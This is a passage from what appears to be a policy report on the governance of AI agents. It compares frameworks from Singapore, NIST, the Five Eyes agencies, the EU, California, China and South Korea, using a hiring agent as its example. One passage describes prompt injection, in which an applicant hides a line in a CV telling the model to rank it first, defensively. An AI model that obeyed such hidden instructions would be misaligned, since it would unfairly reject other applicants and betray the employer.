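| Exposure to outsiders | Reads documents that trusted staff maintain | Reads files that strangers send in |
| Outside suppliers | Runs on technology built in-house | Runs on another company's model |

The framework has no scores or weights, so this exercise shows where the risks are but not whether they are too high. The next step is to limit the agent by giving it only the tools and data it needs, and IMDA recommends enforcing those limits through software rather than instructions. An employer that doesn't want its agent to send rejections should remove the agent's permission to send them, because a model can fail to follow an instruction.

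One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company might set these limits. Dayos, which sells business automation software, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Using the same criteria, a company might let the hiring agent book interviews on its own but not reject anyone.

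Some risk always remains, and IMDA leaves each organisation to decide whether it is tolerable. That is reasonable when the organisation bears the harm from a mistake. In hiring, mistakes mostly harm applicants, who have no say in the decision.

The next dimension is to *make humans meaningfully accountable*. Inside the company, leaders should decide what agents may do, product teams should test and monitor them, and security teams should look for weaknesses. Contracts with suppliers should settle who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. IMDA also suggests asking suppliers for features such as records of which tools an agent used. If a supplier cannot provide these features, the company should consider another product or give the agent less access.

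People should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and IMDA counts sending communications as irreversible. But reviewers are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has usually been right. Version 1.5 therefore recommends tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take. A recruiter who approves 200 rejections in ten minutes spends three seconds on each, which is too short to review an application. A low overruling rate is harder to interpret, because it might mean that reviewers approve everything or that the agent makes few mistakes. An employer could find out which by adding a few applications that it knows the agent has misjudged.

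IMDA's recruitment example is X0PA, a software company whose agents score and rank candidates. Recruiters still decide whom to shortlist and select, and X0PA trains them to expect certain errors from the agents, such as misreading unusual career paths. The hiring agent in this report's example rejects some candidates without a recruiter making the decision.

Under the heading *implement technical controls and processes*, IMDA recommends testing an agent's whole workflow, including its reasoning and use of tools, rather than only the final result. In a trial by Google and several Singapore agencies, an agent that helped people apply for social assistance included personal details that the application did not need in a significant number of cases. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to include everything. A test that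 checked only whether the agent completed the form could have missed this.

Companies should then introduce agents gradually, keep monitoring them, and review changes according to risk. IMDA treats a model update as a material change that may require a full governance review. The EU's 2026 amendment does not settle how to treat model updates, but the consequences could be greater because an update could bring an older system under the high-risk rules, while IMDA's approach leads only to an internal review.

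The last dimension is to *enable end-user responsibility*. People who deal with a company's agent should know what it can do, how it uses their data and whom to contact if they are unhappy with a decision. Employees who work with agents also need training, partly to keep skills they no longer practise. A recruiter who has stopped reading CVs will eventually struggle to tell whether the agent reads them well. The term "end-user responsibility" does not describe rejected applicants well, because they have no responsibility for the agent, and they would benefit most from having someone to contact.

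### NIST's initiative

The United States started later and has published its work in pieces. In February 2026 NIST launched a programme that aims to get people to adopt agents with confidence and to secure American "dominance at the technological frontier". NIST's announcement warned that if people cannot rely on agents, or if agents cannot work with other systems, the result may be a fragmented market and slow adoption. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) sets out three pillars:

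- **Industry-led standards.** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines. It also works to keep the United States in a leading role in international standards bodies.
- **Community-led protocols.** Protocols are shared formats that agents use to communicate with tools and with each other. NIST tries to remove obstacles to compatible protocols, and the National Science Foundation funds work on the security of open-source ones.
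- **Research.** NIST studies how agents can prove their identity and develops tests of their security.

These pillars focus on security and compatibility. They could make it harder for an attacker to hijack the hiring agent and easier for the agent to work with an applicant's calendar, but they would not make its decisions fair.

NIST first asked for comments on agent security, due 9 March, and on a concept paper about identity and authorisation, due 2 April. The centre in charge, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now has "Super Intelligence" in its name, in line with the administration's new term for AI.

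NIST's main finished guidance on agents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It contains ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents while companies train or test agents. In the same month, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) continued NIST's series of blog posts on agent identity. In November, NIST published *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a May meeting with more than 400 participants. It lists future work, including an update to NIST's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents.

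Two larger documents are still drafts. In November NIST (2026) released a catalogue of attacks on agentic systems and ways to reduce them, with comments due by 18 December. On 9 December NIST (2026) released a draft second version of its general 2023 framework for managing AI risks. An employer can use the finished documents to prepare for problems, but none of them is a technical standard it could test the hiring agent against.

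### The Five Eyes guidance

The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The 30-page document is the group's first cybersecurity guidance specifically about agentic AI, according to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

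According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), the agencies warn that agents inherit the weaknesses of language models, give attackers more ways in and make it harder to establish who is accountable. They ask organisations to build in security controls from the start and to deploy agents gradually, beginning with lower-risk tasks.

An inherited weakness becomes more serious in the hiring agent. Language models can mistake text in a document for an instruction, and attackers exploit this through *prompt injection*. An applicant could hide a line in a CV instructing the model to rank that CV first. If the model only summarises CVs for a recruiter, the result is a misleading summary, but an agent that follows the line could book the applicant an interview and reject other people. An employer following the agencies' advice might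 start by letting the agent request missing documents, and add further powers only after testing it with CVs that contain such instructions.

The guidance is not binding, but Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI* (2026) tells companies to expect growing pressure to comply and to build "defensible records of risk mitigation". This is sensible legal advice, although good records do not guarantee that the precautions work.

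### The bank regulators' exclusion

US bank regulators chose to leave agents out of their main guidance on models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, covers the risk that a bank loses money or makes poor decisions because a model is wrong or misused. A "model" here is a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as a credit score.

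SR 26-2 recommends testing models before use, monitoring them afterwards and having independent experts challenge them. It is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

If a bank's AI lending agent uses a conventional credit-scoring model to decide which customers to ask for more documents, the guidance covers the model but not the agent.

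The exclusion has less legal effect than it might seem, because SR 26-2 does not bind banks even where it applies. The OCC (2026) states in its bulletin that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance, though they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. Under the footnote, banks should also use their existing risk management to choose controls for anything the guidance leaves out. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, made a similar point on 1 May, and that the OCC is reviewing its expectations for banks that want to use AI.

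Even so, American Banker is right to criticize that bankers must work out the hardest questions for themselves. Banks need guidance on agents because agents are new, though that is also a good reason to keep the guidance short and provisional.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

Unlike the texts above, ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard to which organisations can be certified. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023. It covers an AI *management system*, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out.

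An independent body audits the management system and issues a certificate, normally valid for three years with a check each year. The certificate applies to a stated scope, which may be a single department or product line, so a buyer should read the scope before relying on the certificate. Certification does not show that any particular agent is accurate, fair or secure.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not create a presumption of compliance with the EU's AI Act, because it is not a harmonised standard. It lets an organisation set its own objectives for AI, whereas the Act requires providers to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

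### The missing European standards

In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards to support the AI Act. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity, and set a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed the deadline, and their draft standard on quality management, prEN 18286, reached public consultation only in October 2025. The standards were still late when the EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026.

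A company can use a draft standard to prepare, but the presumption of conformity begins only when the Commission cites the final version. If the employer wants that presumption by 2 December 2027, it therefore has a year or less to adapt its hiring agent to standards that may still change. It can also comply without the standards, but it would then have to persuade a regulator that its own methods are good enough.

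### What to control, and how

The main text of Singapore's framework is open to a common complaint about such guidance, that it describes what to control without explaining how. It recommends alert thresholds without proposing any, and warns about low overruling rates without saying what counts as low. The case studies are more specific. Tencent's coding agent, for example, can read files freely but needs approval to change them. But the companies are describing their own products, so the case studies are more useful as examples than as evidence that the controls work. IMDA is also writing guidelines on testing agents, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which could supply some of the missing detail.

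Defenders of general guidance can reply that detailed instructions would soon be out of date. NIST, NSA and CISA expect that "new technical solutions will continue to reshape the details of implementation". The record supports this argument, since IMDA revised its framework within four months to add advice on risks from several agents working together, while the European standards were still overdue three years after the Commission requested them.

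The rapid change in AI models is a strong reason for frameworks to leave technical methods open, but a weaker reason to leave out targets. For example, how often an agent may wrongly reject a qualified applicant is a question of fairness, and the answer does not change when a new model comes out. Frequent revisions to a framework also complicate contracts, which should name the version a supplier must follow.

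An employer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could still be valid even if its hiring agent rejected every applicant with a foreign degree for a week. An auditor would have checked that the employer assesses risks and monitors its systems, but would not normally have tested how the agent treats foreign degrees.

Certifying the agent's behaviour instead would require large, repeated tests. Suppose a tester gives the agent 300 representative applications from qualified people and it wrongly rejects none. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)^300. That chance falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 1%, so the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is no higher than about 1%. An employer with 10,000 qualified applicants a year could therefore still wrongly reject up to about 100 of them. Lowering that limit to ten would take about 3,000 test applications without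 an error, and the employer would have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model.

A management process is useful here because someone has to notice that the model has changed and order the new test. The employer would do best to require notice of model changes in its contract with the developer, rerun a fixed set of test applications after each change, and keep the results. If a rejected applicant sued, those results would be better evidence of reasonable care than the certificate.

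## Telling people and other systems that an AI is acting

An applicant who gets an email from the hiring agent may want to know whether they are corresponding with an AI system, whether AI wrote the words, and whom the sender represents. The rules treat these questions separately. An *interaction notice* tells people that they are dealing with an AI system. A *content mark* shows that AI made or altered a text, image, video or recording. A *principal disclosure* names the person or company an agent acts for, known in law as the principal.

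Who wrote a message, who sent it and whom the sender represents are separate questions. If a recruiter emails an applicant a draft written by an AI, the applicant is still dealing with a human. If an AI agent sends a standard letter written by a lawyer, the applicant is dealing with an AI even though a human wrote the words. The label "AI-generated" also doesn't identify the sender, which could be the employer, a recruitment agency or a fraudster.

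### The EU's interaction notice

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied to systems in every risk class since 2 August 2026. Its requirement to tell people they are interacting with an AI has no grace period for older systems, so the hiring agent has to disclose that it is an AI now, even though the high-risk rules have been delayed.

Article 50(1) requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system", in the consolidated text that Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces. The employer is the hiring agent's provider, so this duty falls on the employer. The model's developer has no duty under Article 50, though the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) encourage model developers to help.

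Interaction means a two-way exchange, but one message and one reply are enough, and the AI may start the exchange. The interaction must also be direct. Paragraph 1 does not cover a tool that helps a customer service worker draft replies, because the customer hears from the worker.

The Act makes two exceptions. One covers systems authorised by law to detect or investigate crime, such as an undercover AI agent, though a police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must still disclose itself. The other applies when the AI is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The European Commission would allow this exception only where an average member of the likely audience has almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot doesn't, even though most people know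 such chatbots exist. An agent that writes fluent emails to the general public is unlikely to qualify.

### What the guidelines add for agents

Article 50 does not mention agents, but the European Commission discusses them. Agents that make bookings, negotiate or manage correspondence come under paragraph 1 if they can interact with the people who instruct them or with anyone else. When a provider can't foresee every such interaction, as is often the case, it should build the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to reach a person. The agent should also disclose this to the person instructing it at key steps such as authorisation and reporting, including when it relies on another AI system's output.

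Under the guidelines, agents must also disclose the person on whose behalf they act. The legal basis for this is thin, because paragraph 1 requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI. The Commission reasons that people need to know who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for the consequences, which is a good argument for creating such a duty but not strong evidence that the Act contains one. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a company that labelled its agent as an AI but concealed whom it acted for would have a respectable defence. The legal basis for disclosure is stronger in hiring, because EU data protection law already obliges employers to tell applicants who is handling their data.

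The notice must arrive no later than the first interaction. For an agent's emails, the guidelines give the example of an AI label at the top. They reject several cheaper methods when a provider uses them alone:

- a clause in the terms and conditions;
- metadata that only software can read;
- a vague word such as "assistant";
- a technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs".

One prominent notice will usually do. Longer or riskier exchanges may need reminders, and a system must disclose its nature whenever someone asks.

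### Marks and labels on content

Paragraph 2 requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-made. The mark shows how the content was made but doesn't identify who made it, so it can't replace a principal disclosure.

The European Commission's test for agents is whether people will perceive the output, so an email or a report needs a mark. A chain of thought, a request to a website, or a message between two agents that no person will see does not need one. Spellchecking and translation are exempt, but summaries are not. A narrow exception for technical business documents covers only output that stays inside the company. The hiring agent's letters therefore need marks. The employer may rely on marks that the model's developer builds in, but remains responsible for them.

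Short emails are hard to mark in a way that survives copying. In a method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, software sorts the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before the model picks each new word, then nudges the model towards green. A detector repeats the sorting and counts. With equal halves, a text of *T* tokens containing *G* green ones gets the score

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

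which measures how far the count exceeds what chance would produce. Suppose the nudge raises the green share to 65%. A 300-token letter then has 195 green tokens and scores about 5.2, which unmarked text would reach roughly once in ten million cases. A 60-token rejection has 39 and scores about 2.3, which unmarked text would reach about once in a hundred. A detector that relied on such a score would wrongly flag a great many human emails. The Act requires only what is technically feasible, so an employer might put the mark in the email's metadata instead, where it lasts until somebody copies the text into another document.

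Paragraph 3 requires deployers to tell people when a system uses biometric data, such as their faces or voices, to read their emotions or sort them into categories. Even when deployers give this notice, the Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace, with narrow exceptions, and the Commission has applied that ban to recruitment too.

Paragraph 4 also applies to deployers, who must visibly or audibly label *deep fakes*, realistic AI-made images, recordings or videos that could pass as authentic. They must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance and someone holds editorial responsibility. Private professional correspondence does not count as published, so paragraph 4 does not cover the agent's emails.

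The remaining paragraphs are about procedure. Paragraph 5 sets the timing of notices and requires them to be clear and accessible. Paragraph 6 preserves other transparency duties, including one that will require employers to tell applicants when a high-risk system helps to decide about them. Paragraph 7 provides for codes of practice, and is the only part of Article 50 that the 2026 amendment changed, according to the reference page *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is voluntary and covers marking and labelling. Companies must work out their own methods for the interaction notice, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Anyone who suspects a breach may complain to a national authority.

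### California, China and South Korea

California's SB 942, the AI Transparency Act, regulates AI-made content but does not require providers to tell people they are interacting with an AI. From 2 August, the act required providers to put a hidden disclosure in AI-made images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and supply a detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). At first it covered only systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. SB 1000, enacted on 30 September with immediate effect, removed that limit and rewrote the detection duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Guidance from before October is therefore out of date.

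The Californian and European marking rules are similar by design. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* quotes the chairs of the group that drafted the EU code's marking rules, who say that the Californian act, SB 942, helped them and that the two sets of rules are aligned. But SB 942 does not cover plain text, which is most of what the hiring agent produces.

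Two other Californian laws come closer to requiring that people be told they are dealing with an AI. Since 2019 the state has banned bots that deceive people about being artificial in order to sell something or sway a vote. The ban does not clearly cover a bot that rejects a job applicant. *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (Focal News, 2026) reports that a law taking effect in 2027 will require large businesses to disclose AI chatbots.

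China's labelling measures spread the work more widely, across service providers, platforms and users. A provider must add a visible label where its output could confuse the public. For text, the label can go at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between. The provider must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, with its name or code and a reference number. Platforms check uploads for these labels and tell readers that content is AI-made, possibly AI-made or suspected to be AI-made. Users who publish AI content must declare it. A user may ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must first explain the user's duty to label it and must keep a record for at least six months. Investigators can use these records, which Article 50 does not require.

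South Korea's AI Basic Act requires a business to tell users in advance that its product or service relies on high-impact or generative AI. The business must also label generative output, and realistic fakes need a label that users can clearly recognise. The advance notice may not reach job applicants, because they fit the act's separate definition of people whom an AI system affects better than its definition of "users". A company that sells a hiring agent might comply by notifying only the employer.

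| Place | Who must disclose | What, and in what form | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Provider | Notice that people can perceive | 2 August 2026 |
| EU | Provider | Machine-readable mark on text, images, audio and video | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems |
| EU | Deployer | Perceptible label on deep fakes and some published text | 2 August 2026 |
| California (SB 942) | Maker of a publicly accessible generative system | Hidden mark in images, video and audio; optional visible label | 2 August 2026, widened on 30 September |
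| China | Service provider, platform and publishing user | Visible label and hidden metadata, including on text | 1 September 2025 |
| South Korea | Business offering the product or service | Advance notice to users; label on output | 22 January 2026 |

Japan, the United Kingdom and Singapore have no general statute that requires any of the three disclosures, and neither does US federal law. New York's RAISE Act does not address them either. New York City requires employers to notify candidates at least ten business days before using an automated tool to judge their applications, but that notice does not cover emails written by AI.

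### How an agent identifier would work

A label at the top of an email is only a claim, and a fraudster can type the same words. An *agent identifier* would let the recipient check the claim. The design that Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, describes uses a signed digital credential. Kroehl works for MolTrust, a company that runs such a system, so the paper is better evidence of how the technique works than of how well. For the hiring agent, a credential of this kind could work as follows:

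1. The agent's software creates two linked cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and shares the public one. An issuer, perhaps a business registry, verifies the employer's identity and signs a credential containing the agent's identifier and public key.
2. The credential binds the agent to the employer by naming the employer as the responsible party. It also states what the agent may do and when its authority expires.
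3. The agent visits an interview-booking website and presents the credential. The website replies with a new random number, which the agent signs with its private key.
4. The website checks that signature with the public key. A thief who copied only the credential would fail here. The website then checks the issuer's signature, the expiry date, the permitted actions and whether the issuer has revoked the credential.
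5. If the agent misbehaves or someone steals its private key, the employer asks the issuer to revoke the credential. Websites that check it afterwards turn the agent away.

In one of Kroehl's examples, a shopping agent may make at most 20 requests an hour, only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. in Zurich, and its credential lasts three months. If nobody could revoke the credential, a thief with the private key might use it for the whole three months. Kroehl's system therefore refuses an agent when it cannot reach the revocation service. This is safer, but a failure at the issuer can lock out every legitimate agent that depends on it.

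A valid credential proves who authorised the agent but doesn't guarantee that the agent will act as intended. If an applicant hijacks the hiring agent with instructions hidden in a CV, the agent's next message will still pass every check as long as the credential allows the action. Tight limits on permitted actions are therefore at least as important as the signature.

The European Commission suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets, and the business wallets it has proposed, could hold such credentials. In the United States, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has started with a more basic problem. According to Kroehl's summary of its concept paper, companies often run agents under generic service accounts, with no identity of their own. A log might then show that "recruitment-service" rejected an applicant, but not which agent did it or who authorised it. Singapore's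 voluntary framework recommends giving each agent a distinct identity, recording whose authority it used, and granting it no more permissions than the person who delegated the task has.

Chan and colleagues went further in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), proposing an identifier for each instance of a system, such as a single chat session. Someone dealing with the instance could use the identifier to look up its safety certifications or find out whom to contact to shut it down. For the hiring agent, this would distinguish the run that screened applicants for one vacancy from all the others, which would help an investigator if only one run went wrong. Chan and colleagues consider identifiers most justified where a system can have large effects, for example by moving money or contacting real people. The EU AI Act does not require agents to carry an identifier, and nor do the Californian, Chinese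 or Korean rules.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the hiring agent rejects an applicant who has had no other contact with it. The rejection is better read as part of a one-time interaction, because the applicant submitted an application and the agent answered it, although the employer might argue that a single email from a no-reply address doesn't count. In the EU, the email should say at the top that an AI system wrote and sent it for the named employer. If a recruiter properly reviews the draft and sends it, the interaction notice is not needed, but the text still needs its machine-readable mark. The European Commission warns that the possibility of human review does not by itself remove the duty to give notice. Approval without a real review should not remove it either.

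Suppose the applicant also has an agent, and the two agents negotiate a start date and a salary. Messages between machines fall outside Article 50 if they are not meant to reach a person. But the hiring agent usually cannot tell whether a person or a program reads an inbox, so the employer's safest course is to label every message. The provider of the applicant's agent must ensure that the agent discloses that it is an AI to any recruiter it reaches. Under the guidelines, the agent should also disclose its role to the applicant when it relies on another AI's output. If both agents follow the guidelines, the applicant should learn that the salary offer came from a machine before accepting it. If no person reads the exchange, either agent would need an identifier to know whom the other represents.

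In the last case, the agent signs its emails "Anna Keller, Head of Recruitment", using a real manager's name. The guidelines do not ban this outright, but they treat human-like presentation that could mislead people as insufficient disclosure. "AI system writing for Anna Keller", followed by the company's name, would provide both the interaction notice and the principal disclosure. An imitation of Keller's writing style is not a deep fake, because the Act's definition excludes text. A voicemail in her cloned voice would be a deep fake, and the employer, as deployer, would have to label it audibly. The signature alone would probably not violate California's SB 942 or its 2019 bot law.

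### Privacy, evasion and notice fatigue

Identifiers could be used to track people. If an applicant's agent shows every employer the same credential, the employers could share their records and reconstruct the whole job search. Someone who already has a job may want an agent to ask about salaries discreetly, but the guidelines set no threshold for trivial enquiries, so the agent would have to name that person to the first recruiter it contacts. A better rule would let an agent prove at first only that it acts for a verified person, using a different identifier for each website, and require the name once it applies for a job or agrees to something. Employers have a weaker claim to this protection because they hold most of the power.

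Bad actors are a harder problem, because a fraudster who poses as a recruiter will simply leave out the label. Labels can even help the fraudster if people start to assume that anything unlabelled is human. Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect with news in 2020, when warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without warnings. Identifiers work better against fraudsters, because a website can refuse any agent that lacks a credential. But the fraudster can then claim to be a human, and the website may respond by demanding proof of identity from everyone. That would be a heavy burden on honest people, which is a reason to demand credentials only for actions that can do real damage.

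One objection is that people stop reading notices they see everywhere. The European Commission acknowledges this "banner blindness" and asks providers to adapt notices to the context. There is good evidence that a notice can change behaviour when people pay attention to it. Luo and colleagues (2019) ran a field experiment in which a financial company made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. An undisclosed chatbot sold as well as proficient human workers. Disclosing the chatbot before the conversation reduced purchases by more than 79.7%, largely because customers thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

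This result shows that the information mattered to customers and that companies have a strong motive to withhold it. The chatbot had performed just as well when customers did not know what it was, which suggests that some of them turned down a service they would otherwise have wanted.

Job applicants may react differently. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs and let some of them choose between a human and an AI interviewer, and 78% of that group chose the AI. The experiment did not test the effect of a notice alone, but it suggests that employers risk less by disclosing AI use than the sales experiment implies. It also gave applicants a human alternative, which Article 50 does not require. An employer could offer one cheaply by putting a recruiter's contact details next to the AI label.

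## What developers must publish or file about their models

The AI label on the hiring agent's emails tells an applicant nothing about the model behind them. Only the developer knows how it trained and tested that model. Several laws now oblige developers to share some of this knowledge, using three kinds of document:

- A *safety framework* covers the whole company's approach to severe risks, including which test results would make it add safeguards or delay a release.
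- A *model report* covers one model: what it can do, how the developer tested it and why the developer decided to release it. Developers often publish a version of this as a "system card" or "model card".
- *Technical documentation* covers how a model works and how to use it, such as its architecture, training data and input formats. It usually goes to regulators or to companies that build on the model.

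Readers need both the framework and the model report to check whether a developer kept its promises. For example, if a developer promises in its framework to add extra security for any model that passes a certain hacking test, the report should give the model's result on that test.

### California and New York

The enacted text of California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. They include:

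- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards that follow;
- the review before the developer releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- the protection of unreleased *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, against theft;
- the risks of using models internally.

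The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The model report, which the law calls a *transparency report*, is due by the time the developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller frontier developer must include only its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of third-party evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework.

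SB 53 makes it a violation for a large developer to fail to "comply with" its own framework, but it does not set a level of safety that models must reach. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

New York's RAISE Act will impose nearly the same duties from January 2027. Morrison Foerster calls the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports identical, but they differ slightly because the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. The New York office that administers the act may also write rules requiring more disclosure, which could widen the difference.

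New York also requires large developers to file a statement identifying their owners. A privately held developer must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more. The statement helps the state identify who controls a developer, but it doesn't include information about the developer's models.

### The EU's law and its code of practice

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models, including those that fall well below the American thresholds. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers to:

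- keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give information to companies that want to build the model into their own systems;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Only the training summary has to be public. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

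Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models and, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Under *Annex XI*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, their technical documentation must also include evaluation results and, where applicable, a description of adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

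The safety framework and the model report come from the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Neither article mentions them. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that the code's safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

For a developer that signs the code, releasing a new model with systemic risk works as follows:

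1. The developer approves its framework at least two weeks before release and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.
2. It gives the AI Office a Model Report by the release date. The AI Office may accept the full report up to 15 business days late from a developer acting in good faith, but the developer must first send an interim version that explains why it considers the risks acceptable.
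3. It updates the report if something undermines that explanation, such as giving the model new tools or letting it compute for longer on each task. Its most capable models generally need an update at least every six months.
4. It publishes summaries of the framework and the report, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The Model Report requires much more than California's transparency report. The developer must justify releasing the model, state its safety margins, and describe the conditions under which the justification would fail. The developer must also provide all relevant evaluation results, any available reports from external evaluators, and the *system prompt* (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message).

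For each relevant evaluation, the developer must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These can reveal whether a model failed a hacking test because it lacked the skill or because the test software crashed. However, a fault that affected 20% of the test runs would have about a 33% chance (0.8^5) of appearing in none of the five samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

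### What the employer receives

Article 53 entitles the employer that built the hiring agent to information from the model's developer. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum the developer must provide, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies and architecture, how it interacts with other software, how much text it can take in at once, and where its training data came from.

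This would help the employer connect the model to its email and calendar, but would help less with checking whether the model treats foreign degrees fairly. Annex XI requires the documentation for regulators to cover methods for detecting identifiable biases in the training data, where applicable, but Annex XII has no matching item. The employer can still cite Article 53's general rule that the information must give it a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable it to comply with the Act. A developer could reasonably reply that it has never tested the model on job applications. The employer would then have to run its own tests, which it should do anyway because its instructions also affect the results.

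SB 53 and the RAISE Act give the employer no comparable right to technical information. The employer can still read the public transparency report, which covers the model's intended uses and restrictions and might show that the developer advises against using the model in hiring.

### Public, confidential and redacted

| Information | Who receives it | What the developer may leave out |
|---|---|---|
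| California and New York: framework and transparency report | The public | What it must redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws |
| California and New York: summaries of risks from internal use | A state office, in confidence | The laws give no specific grounds for redaction |
| EU: summary of training content | The public | Detail beyond what the AI Office's template requires |
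| EU: technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities, on request | No exception for trade secrets, but officials must keep them confidential |
| EU: information for companies that build on the model | Those companies | Trade secrets and other protected business information |
| EU code: full framework and Model Report | AI Office | Nothing, except where national security law requires redactions to the Model Report |
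| EU code: summaries of both | The public, where necessary for safety | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |

A developer that redacts a document in California or New York must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. The EU code has no such rule for its public summaries, so outsiders may not be able to tell when something has been left out. However, the AI Office automatically receives the full European documents, while California's law does not require developers to file unredacted frameworks with the state.

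New York's confidentiality rule appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts internal-use reports made under section 1421 from public records requests, but the duty to make those reports is in section 1422. The legislature clearly meant to keep them confidential, though a journalist's lawyer might argue that the exemption doesn't cover them.

### China's filing system and the other jurisdictions

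China relies more on filing before launch than on publication. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers of services open to the public to complete a security assessment and an algorithm filing if those services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers general chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration's local offices handle applications first, then pass them to the national office.

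An applicant submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and requires at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers to be acceptable. The Cyberspace Administration publishes the names and filing numbers of approved services but not their self-assessments.

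This gives officials more power than SB 53 gives California, because they can keep a service off the market, but the public learns much less. The tests focus on what a model writes, including political content, discrimination and privacy violations, rather than on what an agent does with its tools.

The Chinese rules exempt organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public. The employer could argue that its hiring agent is an internal recruitment tool, although the agent's emails reach the public. If the exemption does not apply, the employer would be much better off with a model that has already completed the filing process.

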